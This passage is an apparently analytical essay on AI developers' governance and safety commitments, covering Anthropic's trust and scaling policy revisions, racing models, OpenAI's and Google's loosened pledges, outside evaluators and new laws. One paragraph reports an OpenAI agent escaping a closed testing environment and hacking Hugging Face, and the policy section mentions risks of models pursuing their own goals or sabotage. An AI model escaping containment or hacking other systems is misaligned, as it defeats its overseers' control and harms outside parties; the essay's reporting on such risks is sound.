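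How the employees would vote is hard to predict. Many joined Anthropic because of its mission, and they might trust the trustees' warning. But OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly supported their chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's employees would be voting on $3.4 billion of revenue for a company in which many of them own shares. They would also have to decide quickly, because the company could withdraw a released model but couldn't undo any harm it had already done.

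If the trust did win, the founders could not use their 50.1% to remove its directors, because that vote covers only the three stockholder seats. But they could threaten to resign and take much of the staff with them. They might also ask employees to help curb the trust's powers. The trust can therefore lose the dispute even after winning a vote, as OpenAI's board did.

Investors would have little chance of winning in court. An investor with about 24,000 shares, worth $2 million at the offer price of $83, could sue over how the board balances profit and public benefit. But Delaware law gives directors so much discretion that they would probably be safe whether they withheld the model or released it. The trust probably couldn't bring such a suit, because it owns a single share with no right to profits, but it could presumably sue to defend its right to elect directors.

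### xAI and Google DeepMind

xAI, the AI developer that Musk started in 2023, was a benefit corporation under Nevada law. By May 2024 it had given up that status, at a time when Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. Nothing outside the company stopped it from doing so. As at Allbirds, the purpose lasted as long as the people with the votes wanted it.

DeepMind, a London laboratory, sold itself to Google in 2014 and then spent years negotiating for more independence. Its leaders wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, so that a single company wouldn't control very powerful AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had paid for the laboratory and was covering its large costs, so it had little reason to give up control. The talks ended without an agreement in 2021, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with another of its research groups.

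The timing of these protections probably mattered. Anthropic created its trust while it was still raising money from investors who could accept the terms or decline to invest. OpenAI was controlled by a charity before its investors arrived. DeepMind asked for protection after the company was sold, when it had much less to bargain with. Ben & Jerry's did better by writing its independent board into the sale agreement, although most of the directors still lost their seats.

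| Developer | Who can undo the arrangement | Who can sue to enforce the mission |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation's board, subject to the conditions agreed with the attorneys general | The attorneys general; shareholders with a large enough stake; perhaps donors, if they sue in time |
| Anthropic | The founders with the employees' support, as Mowshowitz reads the filing | Shareholders with a large enough stake; under the 2023 terms, the company and some long-standing groups of shareholders can enforce the trust |
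| xAI | Its owners, who have already done so | Nobody |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | Nobody |

The lawyers for Anthropic's trust gave the right to enforce it to the company and to groups of stockholders who had owned enough stock for long enough, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post that quotes the lawyers. These are the people the trust is supposed to restrain, and they have the least reason to complain if it does nothing. The attorneys general who oversee OpenAI have no such conflict of interest, but no official has the same power over Anthropic because it was never a charity.

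### Too little power or too much?

Lévesque compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concludes that all three, despite their different structures, put financial interest first whenever there is a tension. Training AI costs so much that each company must keep raising money. Roberto Tallarita, who worked with Lucian Bebchuk to test the Business Roundtable's pledge, made a similar argument about OpenAI in 2023. He wrote that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive" when a company needs so much cash.

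The three companies do need money, but comparing them can't show that corporate structure makes no difference. They compete for the same customers, staff and computer chips, so they might behave alike even if one had a much stronger board. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

Anthropic has at least kept its suppliers from gaining control through their shares. Google, Nvidia and five other technology companies bought $26 billion of stock alongside the public offering, all of it without general voting rights. They may still have influence through contracts. Google had promised Anthropic another $10 billion of financing, subject to conditions, and AMD's remaining $2.5 billion depends on the delivery and use of its chips. Zinner stresses that such terms don't prove that any supplier has used them to pressure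 Anthropic. But if Anthropic held back several models and began to run short of cash, those conditions could give suppliers more influence than votes would.

Gadinis sees some value in the PBC form. When Musk offered to buy Twitter in 2022 for far more than its advisers thought it was worth, its directors could hardly refuse, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run it. A PBC's directors would have more freedom to say no. At Anthropic the founders and the trust already stand in the way of an unwanted buyer, so the legal form matters more as a defence for directors who turn down a high price. Gadinis also thinks a stock market listing will help outsiders follow what Anthropic does, because investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust.

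Fried and Reiter worry instead that guardians may do too much. They point to Ben & Jerry's, where the independent directors tried to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever responded by giving the Israeli licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's crisis and expect few firms to copy either arrangement. Their forecast rests on only two cases, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

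They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do much for society, because rivals without guardians will rush to take any business those companies refuse. This replacement logic is weaker when the leading company is six months ahead, because a delay then gives governments and other companies six months to prepare.

In both failures, the guardians took a drastic step against people they depended on. Unilever controlled Ben & Jerry's finances and operations, and OpenAI's staff could leave with Altman. A smaller power may therefore be easier to use. OpenAI's safety committee can hold back one model without dismissing anyone, and employees are less likely to resign over a delayed product than over losing their chief executive. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power over a single release, so in a serious disagreement they would have to start by replacing directors.

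## Which AI safety commitments have held under competition

The powers of OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trustees will matter most when either company wants to break a safety promise. AI developers have made many such promises since 2023, under heavier pressure than brewers or soap makers usually face.

A dye works can fall a year behind its rival and still sell its services, but an AI developer that falls behind may never catch up, because AI now does much of the work of building better AI. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. Customers also feel little of the worst harm. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have paid for the model, so they can't punish its developer by shopping elsewhere. Developers need more money, too, than patient investors are likely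 to supply. Anthropic's public offering alone raised $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

### Why racing teams take less care

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and *μ* and chooses how much care to take, *s*, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

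A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The number *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows its own skill or anyone else's. A team that takes a little less care is more likely to win, but its victory is more dangerous. With *n* teams, these effects balance at

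*s* = *μ*/(*ne*)

or at full care if the formula gives more than 1. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Care only pays off for a team that wins, and each of five teams has just one chance in five. Enmity matters as much as numbers. If the two teams valued a rival's safe success half as much as their own, they would both take full care.

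Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's skill, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. The runner-up can overtake only by taking at least *Δ* less care than the leader. This is worth doing if the leader's care is above *Δ*/*e*, so the leader takes only that much care. With *μ* and *e* at 1, the average lead between two teams is a third, and the chance of disaster averages 67%, compared with 50% when neither team knows the other's skill. OpenAI's Sam Altman told a conference that the rivalry between developers was a "race dynamic in the fog of war", NPR reported. In this model, not knowing a rival's skill makes disaster less likely.

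The model assumes one race with one winner, whereas several companies now sell AI models of similar ability and compete again with every release. It also leaves out the possibilities that being careful attracts customers or recruits and that teams agree to slow down together.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that such agreements can be in developers' own interest. Suppose two developers each earn 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careless, it earns 12 and the other earns 2. Each then earns more by being careless, whatever the other does. But suppose any carelessness also lowers both developers' earnings by 3, because an accident would turn the public against the whole industry. A careless developer with a careful rival now earns only 9, so each does best to be careful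 if it expects the other to be. If it expects the other to be careless, it still earns more by being careless too.

Trust therefore matters a great deal, and Askell and colleagues suggest building it through joint research, outside oversight and rewards for good conduct. They also want developers to learn more about one another's safety practices. Information about developers' skill made the race more dangerous, so an inspector could reduce the danger by reporting on a company's safeguards without revealing how close it is to its next breakthrough.

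In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it, and that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic and elsewhere. American nuclear operators drew the same lesson from Three Mile Island, though they also had a regulator that could close a plant.

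### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best-known promise of restraint in AI was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which set out the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels. If a model became dangerously capable, for example if it made a catastrophe substantially easier to cause, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. Without them, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

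A footnote in the 2023 policy also rejected the excuse that competitors were doing the same, saying that the danger from other companies' language models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy's second version widened this exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

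The policy changed often, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records most of the steps:

| Version | Change in what Anthropic had promised |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Wider exception for rivals' conduct; up to six months between full tests instead of three |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below |
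| 2.2, May 2025 | Required security no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more pledge to pause whenever safeguards fall short; new public goals and risk reports |
| 3.1, April 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may still pause when no rule requires it |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers |
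| 3.4, July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Some of these changes strengthened oversight, but the May 2025 change narrowed the security standard in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet it.

Anthropic met the third safety level. It built filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it has kept them. Anthropic (2026) says that this was possible at reasonable cost, and credits the RSP with pushing staff to do the work. Anthropic had earlier admitted to small lapses, which it lists on its policy page, including a set of tests that it finished three days late. The expensive part of the promise, a commitment to pause, lasted 29 months, but Anthropic never had to pause or give up a release because of it.

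### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. And a company acting alone might be unable to build the strongest safeguards, since a RAND study had found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

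The central argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), though, is that if one developer paused and the others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

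Arms exporters also argue that if they refuse to sell, someone else will, but this argument adds that refusing makes things worse. Whether that is true depends on how much risk a pause removes and how much it adds. Suppose that Anthropic's models add 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and a careless rival's models add 5. A pause by Anthropic would remove its 2 points, so it would make the world less safe only if it raised the rival's risk by more than 2 points, perhaps because the rival took over Anthropic's customers or because safety research slowed down. Anthropic's announcement includes no estimate of that effect. A pause could also lower the rival's risk by easing the race or alarming governments. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signaled that the risks were serious, and that a report admitting high risk while justifying a release won't have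 the same effect.

The new policy still requires a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Under version 3.4, a model is highly capable, roughly, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress.

In the first situation, Anthropic has or is about to have such a model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it "will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this", but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

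In the other, Anthropic has "strong evidence that all competitors" that have such models, or are close to having them, can also make strong arguments of this kind. It must then "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors" and delay until it does. Under a further clause, it should match any better safeguard that a rival has adopted if the cost is similar, but it need not delay a model to do so.

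These rules do not cover the most likely case, in which at least one careless rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a leader with a small lead will take little care, and the policy does not require a delay in that position. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its managers.

The rewrite also removed a requirement that Anthropic might soon have triggered. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that its newest model had not crossed this threshold but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, with a model getting close to the threshold, version 3.0 replaced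 it with a much higher one. Anthropic wasn't hiding the problem, since it continued to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite negatively but came to cautiously favour it. A company that would have to pause if it admitted to crossing a threshold has a reason not to admit it. They prefer an honest statement of what Anthropic will do to a promise it would probably have found a way around. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use. They are less happy that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they worry that companies which copied the original policy will now weaken theirs too without adopting the new reports.

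Their argument for honesty is good, but if nobody expected Anthropic to keep the pledge when it became expensive, the pledge was a weak restraint even in 2023. Many people, including some who chose to work there, understood it as binding, and according to Williams and Freund, the company did not correct them.

### A new promise and an old complaint

By September 2026, Amodei had become convinced that the industry must slow down, but he still opposed stopping. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

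On the day Anthropic's shares began trading that month, he went further. He said of the company's models that it would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and that it would not bend to business or political pressure. This is close to the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, but it includes no threshold or test, and nobody outside the company can hold him to it. The pressure is also greater now. NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion of its equity, or about $44 million each on average. If a long delay cut the share price by a tenth, the average employee would lose more than $4 million.

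The day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the dropped pledge, and that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to have agreed on what Anthropic should do instead.

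Anthropic cannot easily rebut the charge that it is racing, because its strategy requires it to stay near the front. Amodei admits that his approach works best for a leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can check such claims only when the sacrifice was visible, as in the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

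### Promises that OpenAI and Google loosened

Anthropic wasn't the first developer to loosen a promise under competition.

| Promise | Before | After | Stated reason | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's release rule | Release only models whose risk, after safeguards, is medium or lower (2023) | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones (2025) | A rival's release raises the risk whatever OpenAI does | The least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone |
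| OpenAI's computing pledge | A fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 would go to controlling superhuman AI | OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024 | Other teams would carry on the work | The team reportedly never received what OpenAI had promised |
| Google's limits on use | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms (2018) | No list of forbidden uses; general promises of human oversight and respect for international law (2025) | Democracies should lead in a global competition for AI | Broad language replaced a clear rule |

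To use the exception in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must confirm that the rival's release happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The public announcement is a real improvement on quietly lowering a standard. But staying stronger than the rival may be a weak requirement. If safeguards were scored out of 100, and a careless company released a model at 30, OpenAI could drop from 90 to 31 and still meet that condition, so only its own judgement of the overall risk would prevent the drop.

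OpenAI pledged its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by a fixed date. Fortune reported in 2024 that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get enough. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of the company's total computing power would have shrunk quickly as that total grew. If OpenAI had 100 units at the fixed date and 1,000 four years later, the team would have been entitled to 20 of them, or 2%. OpenAI published no figures that would have let outsiders check whether it kept the pledge, a weakness shared by corporate climate targets that nobody follows up.

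Google promised not to develop AI for weapons in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Employees could then punish Google for breaking the promise, because it was competing hard for their skills. By the time Google dropped the promise in 2025, governments were eager to buy military AI and its rivals were already selling it to them. Google can still refuse a weapons contract under its new principles, but accepting one would not break them.

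### What Anthropic lost at the Pentagon

Anthropic kept two limits on military use of Claude in early 2026, when dropping them would have been easier. The US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic already worked with the military and was willing to continue, but it refused to let Claude be used for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans.

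President Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply chain risk, which could push military contractors to avoid it as well. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Meanwhile, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, and Altman said that it respected similar principles.

The direct loss was small, since Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, or about 0.6% of its revenue for the first nine months of the year. CVS gave up a larger share when it stopped selling tobacco. The label was more dangerous because it threatened sales to companies that also work for the government. Anthropic held to the limits even though it could not have known at the time how far the label's effects would spread.

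The refusal seems to resemble earlier promises that lasted. The limits were specific, Anthropic's staff would easily have noticed a breach, and a company growing so fast could bear the cost. The refusal may also have won some customers and recruits. Amodei says many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Still, limiting how one customer uses a model costs much less than withholding the model from everyone, so the dispute is weak evidence of how Anthropic would handle a pause.

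OpenAI has also given up a stock market listing, though perhaps only temporarily. In September 2026 Altman said the company would postpone the listing until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). At the same time it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion privately at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the delay did not leave it short of investors.

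### Outside evaluators and three dismissals

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices and report incidents. Government supervisors have worked inside banks on similar terms.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received this access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

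These arrangements may let an outsider discover a breach without relying on the company's account, which addresses the problem that undermined many corporate targets. They also go beyond version 3.0 of the RSP, which requires an outside review only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. OpenAI's decision to follow Anthropic is a fair example of the "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for, although the Hugging Face incident also gave OpenAI ample reason to act.

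The evaluators have less power than the inspectors at American nuclear plants. They can publish a critical report, but no insurer will raise the company's premiums because of it and no regulator is ready to act on it. The company also decides whether to renew their access, so an evaluator who expects to lose it after a critical report has a reason to soften the report, even with a guarantee that nobody can veto the text.

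Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, between Amodei's essay and its own announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. They disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

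Outsiders can't settle who is right without seeing what the three disclosed. A company needs to protect its secrets, and an employee who passes them on can do real damage even with good intentions. But the other employees have to guess what they may disclose, and the dismissed researchers feared that the affair had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. If cautious employees tell evaluators only what a manager has approved, the evaluators will learn much less from their new access. The RSP protects staff who report breaches of the policy from retaliation, and lets them send complaints about the official in charge of the policy to a board member. It would help if both companies explicitly extended that protection to anything staff tell an approved evaluator.

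### Promises made together

In July 2023 the White House also announced joint commitments from leading AI companies, including promises to test their models, protect them from theft and report on their abilities. More companies joined later. Anthropic noted that year that the deployment safeguards at its second safety level, which its models already had to meet, largely overlapped with these commitments, so much of the joint promise required nothing extra, at least from Anthropic.

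Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. These theft-protection scores probably understate what companies do, because a company with good security may keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. But outsiders can't check whether a company is keeping its commitment if it doesn't disclose its safeguards.

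At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI developers promised to publish frameworks setting out which risks would be intolerable and what they would do if they couldn't keep a model's risks below that level. Many did, and Williams and Freund count twelve companies with such a framework, including Anthropic. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None scored above 35%, and the lowest scored 8%. The criteria are stricter than what the companies agreed to in Seoul, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. But the scores suggest that companies can satisfy the promise with a document that commits them to little, as chemical companies could under Responsible Care.

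The latest joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed in September 2026. Basu describes it as a single page calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, though it mentions possible future laws.

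The accord covers several of the most important American developers, so it is more complete than the distillers' commitment, which left out beer and wine. But it excludes the Chinese companies that compete with them and specifies no penalty. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more generally to industry self-regulation. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's own company is winning the race.

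A stricter agreement might break competition law. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the pace of progress, but acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

### Which promises the law now enforces

Three laws turn parts of these promises into legal duties. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

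| Promise | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | Yes, and publish it | Yes, and publish it | Yes, for regulators to see |
| Follow the framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the code |
| Report serious incidents to the government | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Let outsiders test the most dangerous models | No | No | Usually, under the code |
| Hold back a model if the risk is unacceptable | Only if the company's framework says so | Only if the company's framework says so | Yes, under the code, by the company's own criteria |
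| Reserve computing power for safety research | No | No | No |
| Refuse military uses | No | No | No |

The first two rows matter more than they may seem to because a developer that ignored its published framework once risked bad publicity, and in California the attorney general can now take it to court. The state also protects employees who report serious dangers. This would help a researcher in Korbak's position who reported to the authorities, but it may not cover a conversation with a private evaluator.

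The company still writes the framework and can change it. SB 53 requires it to publish any major change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, so Anthropic had to explain the change but didn't need permission to make it. Anthropic also sets out its legal obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so a promise that appears only in the RSP may fall outside the law. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to keep its more ambitious promises out of the legal document.

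California's penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned in about eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Anthropic, that would be about $1 billion based on the revenue it reported for the first nine months of 2026 alone, which is enough to change whether it delays a model by a few weeks.

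Older laws may matter more than SB 53. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. Boone reports that Bonta called the company's promises about safety and security deceptive and its conduct a public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

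The court hasn't ruled. If Bonta wins, a developer that takes less care than it advertises could lose what it gained by doing so, a far heavier penalty than any fine under SB 53. The ruling could also lead companies to promise less, because a developer that had never claimed to be safe would be harder to sue for deception, though it could still face the nuisance claim.

Amodei's November essay proposes that Congress require more. Existing laws already cover part of the first of his five principles, the assessment of risks. The other four are testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic says it has taken first steps towards following all five voluntarily, but until Congress acts, its managers can stop whenever they decide a rival has come too close.
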